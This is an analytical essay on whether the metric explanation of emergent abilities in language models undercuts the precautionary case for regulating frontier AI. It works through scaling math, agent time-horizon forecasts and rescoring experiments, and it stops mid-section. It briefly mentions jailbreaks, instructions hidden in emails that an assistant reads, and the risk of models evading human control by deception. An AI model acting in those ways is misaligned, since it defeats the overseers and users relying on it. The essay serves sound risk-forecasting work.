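# Does the Metric Explanation of Emergent Abilities Weaken the Precautionary Case for Regulating Frontier AI?

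## The argument in dispute, step by step

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of writing, and can then translate, calculate, write software and answer questions. In 2022 a group of researchers, most of them at Google, reported that some of these skills, which they called emergent abilities, are missing from small models and appear rather suddenly in large ones. The finding soon entered a policy debate. Some people argued that if useful abilities can arrive without warning, so can dangerous ones, and that governments should therefore set rules for the most advanced systems before there is firm evidence of severe harm. This is the precautionary case for regulating "frontier AI". In 2023 three researchers at Stanford University answered that the sudden jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the models' answers. Some readers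 went further and concluded that dangerous abilities will be visible well in advance, which would leave less need for precaution. The dispute is about whether those further conclusions follow from the Stanford finding.

### Scale, loss, benchmarks and metrics

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training it repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) to make the right token more probable. The scale of training consists of the number of parameters, the amount of text, and the amount of computation, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Developers have mostly raised parameters and computation together, so a "larger" model usually has more parameters and was trained with more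 computation.

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11, and a probability of 1 gives zero. Researchers average this over a lot of text, preferably text the model has not seen, and the average falls along a smooth curve as scale grows. These curves are called scaling laws, and researchers have traced them across more than seven orders of magnitude. They let a developer predict fairly well, before paying for a large training run, what loss the finished model will reach.

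People want a model for what it can do rather than for its loss, so researchers test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. BIG-Bench, one of the best known, has 204 tasks compiled by 450 researchers, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* A metric is the rule that turns the model's answers into a score, and the choice of metric matters a good deal. In the magazine's example, the task is to add 100 and 278. An answer of 376 is nearly right and an answer of −9.34 is far off, but both get zero under exact string match, which gives a point only for an answer identical to the correct one.

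Exact string match and multiple-choice grade are all-or-nothing metrics. Multiple-choice grade gives the point only if the model puts its highest probability on the right option. Partial-credit metrics improve gradually as answers get closer to right. Token edit distance counts the tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If every digit is a token, 376 is one replacement away from 378. The Brier score, on a question with two options, is the squared gap between 1 and the probability that the model gave to the right option, so lower is better. Suppose that as a model grows this probability climbs from 0.30 to 0.49 and then to 0.51. The Brier score goes from 0.49 to 0.26 to 0.24. The multiple-choice grade stays at 0 after the first increase and jumps to 1 after the second, even though the second increase is much smaller.

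### What counts as an emergent ability

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) counts an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The idea comes from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson about changes in quantity that lead to changes in quality. An explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out that the definition doesn't mention whether the ability appears suddenly or unpredictably. Wei and colleagues clearly meant both. In their graphs, performance stays close to random guessing up to some critical scale and then rises well above it, and they hold that nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from smaller models.

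Three-digit addition became the standard example. BIG-Bench has an arithmetic test that combines three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. The smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to zero on it across several orders of magnitude of training computation. The score rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, in the version with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA showed the same pattern at about 10²³ FLOP and 68 billion parameters. Success at four- and five-digit addition appeared only in the full GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. Someone who had seen only the small models' results would have had no obvious reason to expect these jumps.

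The Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a model grasps what a word means in a given sentence, is a less famous but better example of the unpredictability. The full GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when shown a single example. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's architecture or its training objective and suggested building a different kind of model. But more scale was enough. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with roughly eight times the computation, and it scored above chance.

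Wei and colleagues anticipated the objection about metrics. They wrote that exact string match on long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that the loss improved even where task scores were near chance. They still thought the metric was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right, and the loss curves did not let them predict the scale at which a jump would come. They also warned against treating that scale as a fixed property of an ability. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. They added that risks might emerge in the same way, and listed inadvertent deception and the synthesis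 of harmful content among the possibilities.

### The precautionary case

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) give the fullest statement of the policy argument from that period in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with 24 authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. They define frontier AI models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have dangerous capabilities, meaning capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples are helping a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception.

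The word "could" is important in that definition because the models of 2023 did not appear to have such capabilities, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that regulators should assume the next generation might have them, because nobody can reliably predict which model will. They then name three problems that make frontier AI hard to regulate.

The Unexpected Capabilities Problem is that dangerous capabilities can arise "unpredictably and undetected", both during development and after release. The Deployment Safety Problem is that a developer cannot reliably stop people from causing harm with a model after release. Users find prompts that get around its restrictions, known as jailbreaks, attackers hide instructions in emails that an AI assistant will read, and the same writing skill can be used for office work or propaganda. The Proliferation Problem is that capabilities spread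 quickly. In 2023, training a top model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one cost far less, so many more people can misuse such a model than can build it. Developers may publish a model for anyone to download, thieves may steal it, and rivals tend to reproduce a new result within a year or two. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted it on several public websites.

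Only the Unexpected Capabilities Problem has anything directly to do with emergence, and even there emergence is one ingredient among several. Anderljung and colleagues concede at the outset that overall performance, which they measure by loss, has tended to improve smoothly with scale. Specific capabilities, they say, can still improve quite suddenly, and for this they reproduce the graphs of Wei and colleagues, with a note that the matter is debated. The rest of what they list would hold if every curve were smooth:

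- There are so many tasks a general-purpose model might perform that exhaustive testing is nearly impossible.
- Users discover abilities that the developer missed. The most famous discovery is that models solve more problems when the user simply asks them to reason step by step.
- After release, further training on special data, or access to tools such as a search engine, can make a model more capable than it was when its developer tested it.

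Failures can also go unnoticed. Years after GPT-3 came out, one user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. A capability can likewise grow steadily through several generations of models without being detected, if nobody runs the test that would show it. A finding about the shape of scoring curves doesn't address this problem. CSET adds that tests can generally show that a capability is present but cannot show that it is absent.

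The other two problems would exist even if capabilities were predictable. Unpredictability makes them worse, because safeguards have to cover harms the developer doesn't know about, and a developer may publish a model before learning what it can do. Better foresight would therefore ease all three problems somewhat, but models with known dangers would still need safeguards. To address these problems, Anderljung and colleagues propose safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and enforcement that might extend to licensing.

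### The metric explanation

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offer one explanation for the two properties that make emergent abilities interesting, their sharpness and their unpredictability. They argue that a model's error rate per token falls smoothly and predictably with scale, but an all-or-nothing metric makes this improvement look like a sudden leap. A partial-credit metric applied to the same answers shows steady progress. Having few large models to plot makes the illusion worse, as do small test sets, since a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a hundred questions. They support this with a simple mathematical model, re-scored answers from the GPT-3 family, a survey of published BIG-Bench results, and image-processing networks in which they deliberately produced "emergent" abilities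 by picking a harsh metric. They stress that they are not claiming large language models cannot display emergent abilities, only that the ones reported up to then "might likely be a mirage". They also make no claim about dangerous capabilities, beyond noting in the introduction that emergent abilities had raised the fear of larger models acquiring such capabilities without warning.

Getting from there to a conclusion about regulation takes five steps, and different evidence tests each of them.

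1. *The reported jumps come from the metric.* Researchers can test this by scoring the same answers again with partial-credit metrics, and by looking for jumps that survive the change.
2. *The underlying ability improves smoothly.* This claims more than step 1. A smooth score shows that something improves steadily, but the something may be closeness to the right string of digits and not skill at addition. Experiments that train models repeatedly, or at many closely spaced scales, are the better evidence.
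3. *The ability can therefore be extrapolated from smaller models.* Some of this is a question for mathematics, namely how much a smooth trend in one quantity implies about another. The rest calls for forecasts that researchers commit to before they see the larger model, because almost any curve looks foreseeable afterwards.
4. *People will therefore see dangerous capabilities coming.* Now the object of the forecast is no longer a benchmark score. It is the crossing point, the scale or date at which a capability becomes sufficient for severe harm. The record of frontier systems bears on this, and so do trials of what people manage to do with a model's help.
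5. *The precautionary case is therefore weaker.* No experiment decides this one. It depends on whether the case for acting early needs surprise as a premise, and on which regulation one has in mind.

A person can accept the early steps without accepting the rest. In an appendix responding to the Stanford paper, Anderljung and colleagues more or less accept that partial-credit metrics show smoother progress, but they do not accept step 3, because it is often unclear beforehand which partial-credit metric will track what one cares about. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar complaint to Quanta Magazine, saying that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will jump, or when, and that "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable".

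### Who draws the inference, and how far

Schaeffer went further in an interview than he and his co-authors had in print. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from the university's institute for human-centred AI, contrasted the result with an open letter in which more than 1,000 signatories had asked for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, partly because of models' unpredictable "emergent capabilities". The article suggested that this worry could perhaps be set aside. Schaeffer said that artificial general intelligence, a system that would match people across most kinds of intellectual work, might still have huge consequences, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". His claim applies step 4 to general intelligence, which is much harder to score than addition.

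On 2 May 2023, within days of the preprint, Matthew Barnett published a post of the same title, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, on the forum LessWrong (Barnett 2023). He drew the step-4 conclusion conditionally, writing that if AI abilities are predictable, we can forecast dangerous capabilities and need not be taken by surprise. He also saw the result as some evidence against the idea that understanding arrives all at once, an intuition behind scenarios of explosive AI takeoff. In response, he called for more measurement, arguing that the result strengthened the case for a research programme that would build many benchmarks and track how scores on them change with scale. In his view predictability would take work, since forecasting hacking ability, for example, requires someone to build a good benchmark of it.

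The claim also reached the US Congress. According to CSET, the House Science Committee wrote that the work of Wei and colleagues had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis" in the Stanford paper. Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, disagrees. His *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives four reasons why emergent abilities are notable, and two of them hold even if every jump is an artefact of scoring. The first is that nobody specifies these abilities when training a model only to predict the next word. The second is that nobody knows the full range of abilities that existing models have, because nobody has tested all possible tasks. These two reasons are close to the "undetected" half of the Unexpected Capabilities Problem.

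The computer scientist Andrew Ng carries the inference furthest. In a letter in his newsletter, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, Ng (2024) describes how badly his two small children tried to trick him at hide-and-seek. Children learn to deceive gradually, he writes, and so will AI, if it ever does. He illustrates the metric explanation with a combination lock. Suppose an answer has ten independent digits and the score counts only complete answers. A model that gets each digit right 80 per cent of the time opens the lock about 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per digit it succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and at 98 per cent per digit, 82 per cent. Someone who counted correct digits would have seen steady progress throughout. Ng adds a caution about comparing human and machine learning, but concludes that AI's capabilities, including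 its usefulness for harm, will grow gradually and that there will be "plenty of time to spot issues in advance".

"Plenty of time" is a stronger claim than "we will see it coming". It means that the warning time, from a credible forecast of the crossing point to the crossing itself, is longer than the time needed to prepare safeguards or legislation. Gradual growth does not guarantee this. A capability can rise along a smooth curve and still go from harmless to dangerous in less time than a parliament takes to pass a bill. The letter contains no figures for either duration.

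Ng's example from the game of Go creates a difficulty for his argument. As he says, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol after years of gradual improvement in Go programs, but its victory still "took the public by surprise". People who had followed the programs closely could have seen the trend. Governments have to act on the information that reaches them, and the Unexpected Capabilities Problem is partly about how much information that is.

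Ng's confidence is conditional on "we" continuing to red-team AI systems, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to monitor what they can do as they evolve. His letter doesn't mention regulation or say who would make sure that the testing continues. Yet risk assessment before release, scrutiny by outside testers and monitoring after release are all among the minimum standards that Anderljung and colleagues propose, and they doubt that developers will meet such standards without government intervention.

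## Mathematics: what a smooth trend does and does not predict

The metric explanation rests on a calculation short enough to do by hand. The calculation shows how steady progress can produce a sudden jump in a score, which is the first step of the inference. It is also relevant to the third step, extrapolation, because we can use it to work out what a forecaster could have predicted from the smaller models and what information that would have required.

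### From a falling loss to a jump in the score

Schaeffer and colleagues begin with a family of models that share a design and differ in size. Write N for the number of parameters, and suppose that the loss per token falls as a power law:

loss = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is a negative number. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in parameters divides the loss by the same factor, whose size depends on α. The argument would work with any smooth decline, not only a power law.

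Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives p, the probability that the model gets a single token right:

p = exp(−loss)

As the loss sinks towards zero, p climbs smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and that the metric gives a point only if all of them are right. If the model's success on each token is independent of its success on the others, its chance of a perfect answer is p multiplied by itself L times:

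chance of a perfect answer ≈ p^L

Ng's combination lock uses this calculation with L = 10. The chance of getting all 10 right is about 0.11 at p = 0.8, 0.35 at 0.9, 0.60 at 0.95 and 0.90 at 0.99. Token edit distance, a partial-credit metric, is roughly the number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), so it falls linearly as p rises, from 2 to 1 to 0.5 to 0.1 over the same four values.

The table below applies the three formulas to an invented family of models whose loss falls to a quarter with each tenfold increase in parameters.

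| Parameters | Loss per token | p | Average wrong tokens in 10 | Chance that all 10 are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.6 | 0.20 | 8.0 | 0.0000001 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 0.02 |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| 1 trillion | 0.025 | 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.78 |

A plot of only the last column would show a flat line and then a jump, although nothing sudden happened to any of the models.

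When the answer is longer, the sharp rise in success occurs at a larger model size. To keep the same chance of success on an answer four times as long, a model needs a quarter of the loss, which in this family requires ten times as many parameters. On the usual logarithmic scale axis, the curve shifts right without changing shape. Its steepness depends on α, and its position depends on both α and L.

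A small test can also miss substantial partial success. At p = 0.5 the model gets half of all tokens right, but its chance of getting ten in a row right is 1 in 1,024. On a test of 100 questions it will score zero about 91 per cent of the time, and researchers would need around 3,000 questions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one perfect answer. Even at p = 0.6, a score of zero out of 100 is slightly more likely than not.

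The last factor is the spacing between model sizes. When Schaeffer and colleagues did their work, OpenAI offered outside users four sizes of GPT-3, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next, and any improvement that occurs between those two sizes looks like a single jump.

### What the formula takes for granted

In a footnote, Schaeffer and colleagues write that the independence assumption, the weakest part of their argument, is "not true", but they defend it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. In an appendix they add that a constant error rate per token is "empirically false". They also ignore answers with too many or too few tokens.

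Without independence, the average success rate per token only loosely constrains how often a model gets a whole answer right. Suppose p = 0.9 and answers are ten tokens long. A model whose answers are always either entirely right or entirely wrong gives a perfect answer 90 per cent of the time, while a model that makes exactly one mistake in every answer never does. Independent errors give 35 per cent. The result also depends on how errors are spread across questions. If a model is flawless on half the questions and gets 80 per cent of tokens right on the other half, its average is still 0.9, but it gives a perfect answer 55 per cent of the time, even if errors are independent within each question.

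Several researchers have tested a version of the formula on AI agents, which are programs that use a language model and tools such as a code editor to work through long tasks step by step. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, records how often agents complete tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per human-minute fitted these results roughly as well as METR's own curve. This is p^L with minutes in place of tokens. If the length of a task doubles, the chance of success is squared, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-day task has a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-day task. The longest task that an agent completes 80 per cent of the time should then be about a third as long as the longest it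 completes half the time. METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports a bigger gap, with the 80 per cent lengths only a quarter to a sixth as long.

Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis by Gus Hamilton had convinced him that every model's chance of failure per minute falls as a task proceeds. That may also be wrong. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length cannot show whether the failure rate falls within a task. Suppose that each task has its own constant failure rate and some tasks are harder than others. Agents fail the hard tasks early, so the runs still going are mostly on easy tasks, and the average failure rate declines even though the rate for each task stays the same. Zhao therefore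 looked at repeated runs of the same task, which can distinguish the two cases. No model showed clear evidence of a declining rate, and for the five strongest models in the older of METR's two data releases the evidence pointed to a rising one. In the newer release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. All of these results rest on assumptions that the data cannot verify.

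*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) also suggests that errors build up. Mittal gave nine models tasks in which the number of dependent steps could be set exactly. Of three candidate shapes, p^L fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But within long runs, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and models rarely recovered after one mistake. The tasks are synthetic and the models are no longer current, so the result is suggestive at most.

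None of this weakens the metric explanation much. A jump can be explained by the all-or-nothing score lagging far behind the per-token success rate, and a crude formula can establish that lag. Using p^L to forecast the score of a model that doesn't exist yet is much harder, because the formula then has to be close to right.

### Thresholds and hurdles

Wei and colleagues thought a metric could not explain emergence on multiple-choice questions. These questions need a different treatment because there are no probabilities to multiply. The model gives the right option a probability q, which changes smoothly, and its answer is graded correct when q passes a threshold. With two options the threshold is 0.5.

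The score on a whole test jumps more sharply when q is similar across questions. Suppose q for every question is within 0.05 of the average. When the average rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the score goes from 0 to 100 per cent. If q is instead spread evenly up to 0.4 either side of the average, the same improvement moves the score from 44 to 56 per cent. The Brier score, which uses q directly, improves gradually in both cases.

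The computer scientist Boaz Barak offers a physical analogy in *Emergent abilities and grokking*. An athlete is learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump rises a little with each week of training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. If her jumps varied around their average with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, she would clear the hurdle about 2 per cent of the time at an average of 90 centimetres, 16 per cent at 95, 50 per cent at 100 and 98 per cent at 110.

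Barak does not conclude that every emergent ability is a mirage. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a model to get several things right in a row, and changing the metric does not remove that requirement. He adds that people often cannot break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it. So even if we could forecast a larger model's loss precisely, we might not be able to tell which tasks it would solve that a model trained with a tenth of the computation could not.

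A coach can extend the trend in the athlete's jumps and estimate when she will clear the bar, because the jumps and the bar are both measured in centimetres. The trend in a language model's loss can be extended in the same way, but nobody has measured how low the loss must fall before the model gains a particular ability. One reader of Barnett's post on LessWrong objected that he didn't know what level of loss would allow a model to reorganise a large body of code by itself or develop a new pathogen, so a straight line on a graph was of little use to him.

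### A jump that someone could have forecast

A sharp jump in scores can still be predictable. Suppose a researcher has only the models with 1 billion and 10 billion parameters from the invented family. Their scores on a ten-token task, 0 and 2 per cent, give little sign of a coming leap, but their loss fell from 1.6 to 0.4. If earlier models suggest that this fourfold drop is a regular pattern, the researcher can forecast that the next model will have a loss of 0.1, a p of 0.90 and a score of 37 per cent, before any model has shown such a leap. Sanmi Koyejo, the senior author of the Stanford paper, made a similar point when he told Quanta Magazine that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for".

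A change can also be gradual and still hard to predict. A river rises gradually, yet nobody can say a month ahead on which day it will overflow its banks. Gradual change guarantees only that someone who measures often will see it while it is happening. This is useful to a regulator, because testing can catch a gradual rise that nobody forecast, provided the tests run often enough and measure the right thing.

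The researcher's success depended on knowing L, on errors being roughly independent, and on the loss continuing to fall as before. People most readily take the last condition for granted. Ethan Caballero and colleagues offer a rival account in which the power law itself has one or more breaks, and abilities that appear at a break are really abrupt. Schaeffer and colleagues came to accept that both accounts could be true. In their preprint, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but in the published version they called it "possibly responsible for some".

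An average can improve smoothly even when the individual skills behind it appear abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by Eric Michaud and others that language modelling consists of many small skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. If there were 1,000 such skills, each acquired all at once at points spread evenly over five orders of magnitude of scale, every tenfold increase would add 200 skills and the average would improve in an almost perfectly straight line. From that line one could predict that the next tenfold increase would add another 200 skills, but not which ones, so the line would be little help to a regulator worried about a particular skill.

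We need experiments to tell whether real models behave like this. Some early evidence fits poorly with a smooth trend. Wei and colleagues saw the loss curve bend at the point where scores began to rise sharply, and *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a tipping point that remains under partial-credit metrics.

### Small errors in the rate, large errors in the score

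Even if everything is smooth and the formula is exact, a forecaster still has to estimate p, and on long tasks small errors in p become large errors in the predicted score. With L = 50, a forecaster who expects p to be 0.98 will predict a success rate of about 0.36, but the actual rate would be about 0.22 if p were 0.97 and 0.61 if it were 0.99. Misjudging L can distort the forecast just as much. If the task turns out to have 100 steps that must go right instead of 50, a p of 0.98 gives a success rate of about 0.13.

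The problem is worst when forecasting the next model's score, and can be milder when forecasting the scale at which models will reach a given score. Rates of 0.98 and 0.99 correspond to losses of about 0.02 and 0.01. In the invented family, halving the loss takes about three times as many parameters, so the forecast of scale would be off by a factor of about three. That error may be tolerable, given how quickly developers have scaled up their models.

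But the invented family improves fast. If the loss fell by only a tenth with each tenfold increase in parameters, halving it would take nearly four million times as many parameters, and the same small uncertainty about p would leave the crossing point almost completely undetermined. Knowing that a trend is smooth helps less in predicting the crossing point when the trend is flatter, even though a flat, regular curve looks easy to predict.

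### Redrawing the curve afterwards

Some readers of Barnett's post thought the smooth curves were a trick. If a score always rises with scale, one can stretch or squeeze the vertical axis until the points fall on a straight line, however abrupt the rise was. Finding a smooth metric after the fact would then prove nothing. These readers also pointed out that people had chosen accuracy as a metric before anyone knew how scaling would turn out, and that accuracy often corresponds to what users want.

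The objection is mathematically correct. Redrawing the axis adds no information to the scores, so it gives no forecast. For example, if four models score 1, 2, 3 and 60 per cent, we can space those scores equally on the axis and get a perfectly straight line. We can extend the line upwards to a fifth model, but we can't read off its score, because the data don't determine where 70 or 90 should go on the new axis.

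The p^L case is better because the theory specifies in advance how to rescale the score. It implies that the logarithm of the negative logarithm of the score falls in a straight line against the logarithm of N. A forecaster can write this down and mark the axis up to 100 per cent before seeing any results, which could then prove the forecast wrong.

In his reply, Barnett argued that partial credit is not contrived, since someone who had never heard of emergence could easily want to reward nearly correct answers. Teachers seldom mark that way, he said, because detailed marking takes a lot of work and they cannot look up the probability that a student gave to each option. He conceded that the multiple-choice grade is also a fairly natural metric, but thought exact string match was less so. He predicted that if researchers keep using the same two partial-credit metrics, token edit distance and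 the Brier score, they will keep finding progress without jumps on most benchmarks. If they do, that would at least partly refute the charge of fitting curves after the fact.

This is a fair answer to the charge of trickery, because it commits to the metrics in advance, but it is a weaker answer about forecasting. Barnett's prediction could come true on every benchmark while the curves bend in ways that nobody foresaw, since predicting no jumps is a much looser claim than predicting a particular curve. The critics are also still right that a smooth metric helps to forecast a dangerous capability only if somebody knows which value of the metric corresponds to the danger. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* gives a small example of how a metric can diverge from the ability it is meant to measure. On questions with several options, the Brier score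 also depends on how the model spreads its probability over the wrong ones, so a better score does not always mean a better grasp of the task.

### Calculating a crossing point

A forecast of danger needs a trend and a threshold. If a capability grows by repeated doubling, the calculation takes one line:

time until the crossing = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current level)

The logarithm to base 2 counts how many doublings separate the current level from the threshold. One possible measure of the level is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. In a hypothetical example, the current horizon is 10 hours, it doubles every 3 to 7 months, and a capability becomes sufficient for severe harm at a horizon somewhere between 40 hours (a working week) and 320 hours (two working months).

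| Threshold | Doublings needed | Months, if doubling takes 3 | Months, if doubling takes 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 320 hours | 5 | 15 | 35 |

The crossing falls between 6 and 35 months ahead, even though every curve in the example is smooth. Uncertainty about the trend and uncertainty about the threshold contribute about equally to that range. If researchers knew that the threshold was 160 hours, the range would still be 12 to 28 months. If they knew instead that the doubling time was exactly 5 months, it would be 10 to 25 months. Measuring more models more carefully reduces the uncertainty about the trend, and the metric explanation can help, because partial-credit metrics show progress earlier. The metric explanation doesn't help with the threshold, which depends on how much capability a real attacker needs and on what defences are in place.

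The formula is also partly reassuring. Because thresholds enter through a logarithm, misjudging one by a factor of eight shifts the predicted crossing by three doublings, here 9 to 21 months, rather than multiplying the wait by eight. If the assumptions hold, the crossing will not come next week. Whether six months is enough warning depends on how long it takes to prepare, which the formula does not cover.

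The current level is also uncertain. In a note on limitations, METR (2026) puts the error bars on its horizons at a factor of about 2 in each direction historically, and wider for recent models, which are nearing the limit of what the test can measure. An error of a factor of 2 shifts the forecast by one doubling time. If the true horizon in the example lies anywhere between 5 and 20 hours, the range widens to between 3 and 42 months. METR also reports that horizons for computer tasks that rely on vision are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A forecaster who applied a software horizon to such a task would predict the danger five to seven doublings too early, or about 16 to 47 months at the doubling times used here. For a task at which the models are unusually good, the danger would come earlier than forecast.

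Doubling may also speed up or slow down. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, five doublings starting at 7 months take about 29 months instead of 35. Past data may not show which pattern holds. Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four trend shapes to METR's results, and all fitted equally well. He estimated that the horizon would reach 125 years of human work between June 2031 and October 2033 with steady doubling, and between July 2028 and March 2032 with a trend that bends upwards. Even with an exact threshold, these dates span about five years.

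Finally, someone has to decide how reliable a system must be before it counts as dangerous. If the harm requires an agent to get a long plan right at the first attempt, the relevant measure may be the length of task it completes 99 per cent of the time, which is very poorly known. Ord notes that two standard curves fit METR's data about equally well but give lengths that differ by a factor of twenty. That is more than four doublings, or 13 to 30 months in the example. An attacker who can easily try again needs a much less reliable agent. One that succeeds in 2 per cent of independent attempts has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred, so an agent could become dangerous in such an attacker's hands well before it succeeds at the task half the time.

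## Experiments that changed the metric or repeated the training

Researchers can test step 1 by rescoring existing model answers with a more lenient rule, and Schaeffer and colleagues began with this test. Step 2 is more expensive to test because it requires training many models, or training the same model many times.

### The same answers, scored twice

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered on multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. They scored the same answers in two ways. Measured by accuracy, which required every digit to be right, the models showed the familiar jump when the answer had four or five digits. Measured by token edit distance, the answers improved steadily from the smallest model to the largest.

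Schaeffer and colleagues tested two further predictions of the p^L formula. The first was that a small model's accuracy should be tiny but not zero, so a larger test should reveal it. They generated more problems and found that all four models beat chance on both tasks. The second was that each extra digit should multiply accuracy by roughly the same factor, while token edit distance should grow roughly in proportion to answer length. The models' answers fitted both patterns.

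Because the answers stayed the same, nothing inside the models can explain why one curve jumps and the other doesn't. For these two tasks, step 1 is about as secure as an experiment can make it. Step 2 has much less support, because an abrupt change in the wide gap between the two largest models would leave the same four points on the graph. A model can also beat chance without being able to add. A blind guess at the sum of two four-digit numbers is right about once in 18,000 tries, and a model that could only estimate the sum's rough size would do better.

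Token edit distance also may not measure what people care about. Wei points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and nothing else, and he thinks partial credit for a near miss would be arbitrary. Schaeffer and colleagues partly concede this in their limitations. They write that the best metric arguably depends on what people prefer, and that they know of no study of whether human judgement itself has thresholds.

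### Counting the jumps in BIG-Bench

Two arithmetic tasks cannot represent all the reported jumps. But Google's PaLM and several other models with claimed emergent abilities were closed to outside users, so Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that an ability that really arrives abruptly should jump under any reasonable metric, but if the metric is responsible, the jumps should appear mostly under harsh metrics.

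To find candidate jumps they used a formula from BIG-Bench itself, which divides the total change in a score by the typical change between one model size and the next. For example, if five models score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 60 per cent, the total change is 60 points and the typical step is 1 point, which gives 60. If they score 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 per cent, the result is only 4. Of the 39 metrics that BIG-Bench's tasks prefer, at most five showed any jumps by this measure. The formula only flags suspects, so they also used a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand. On that list, jumps appeared under four of the 39 metrics, and two of the four, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92 per cent of them. (The news article from Stanford HAI gives a total of 29 metrics, 25 of them free of jumps, which does not match the paper.)

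The 92 per cent figure is striking but hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses each metric. If most tasks used those two metrics, most jumps would appear under them even if the choice of metric made no difference. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores the same task with several metrics, and that the jumps seldom appear under the others.

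Re-scoring a model's outputs with a different metric is better evidence than counting how often jumps appear under each metric. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" did this for LaMDA, the one model family whose outputs were available, through BIG-Bench. It took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumps as the model gets larger and re-scored them with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared. Other researchers have since challenged this result because of how the Brier score rates a model that knows nothing about the task.

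### Producing a jump on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports of abrupt new abilities in image-processing networks, so they tried to produce such abilities. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. As they widened the narrow layer, the average error in the reconstructed images fell smoothly. They also defined a metric, the share of images whose error was below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, the score stayed near zero and then rose sharply as the layer widened.

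"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports an apparent emergent ability in networks that recognise handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually with network size. When a network got credit only for classifying several characters in a row without a mistake, its score seemed to jump suddenly as size increased. The second curve looks much like published examples of emergence in language models.

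These experiments show that a harsh metric is enough to create a jump, but they can't show that harsh metrics created the jumps in language models.

### Wei's counter-examples

Wei accepts that some jumps vanish under a smoother metric but objects to generalising from them. His best counter-example is a BIG-Bench task in which models transliterate text to or from the International Phonetic Alphabet. The cross-entropy loss on the right answer also has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend, so an all-or-nothing score cannot be the whole cause of the jump.

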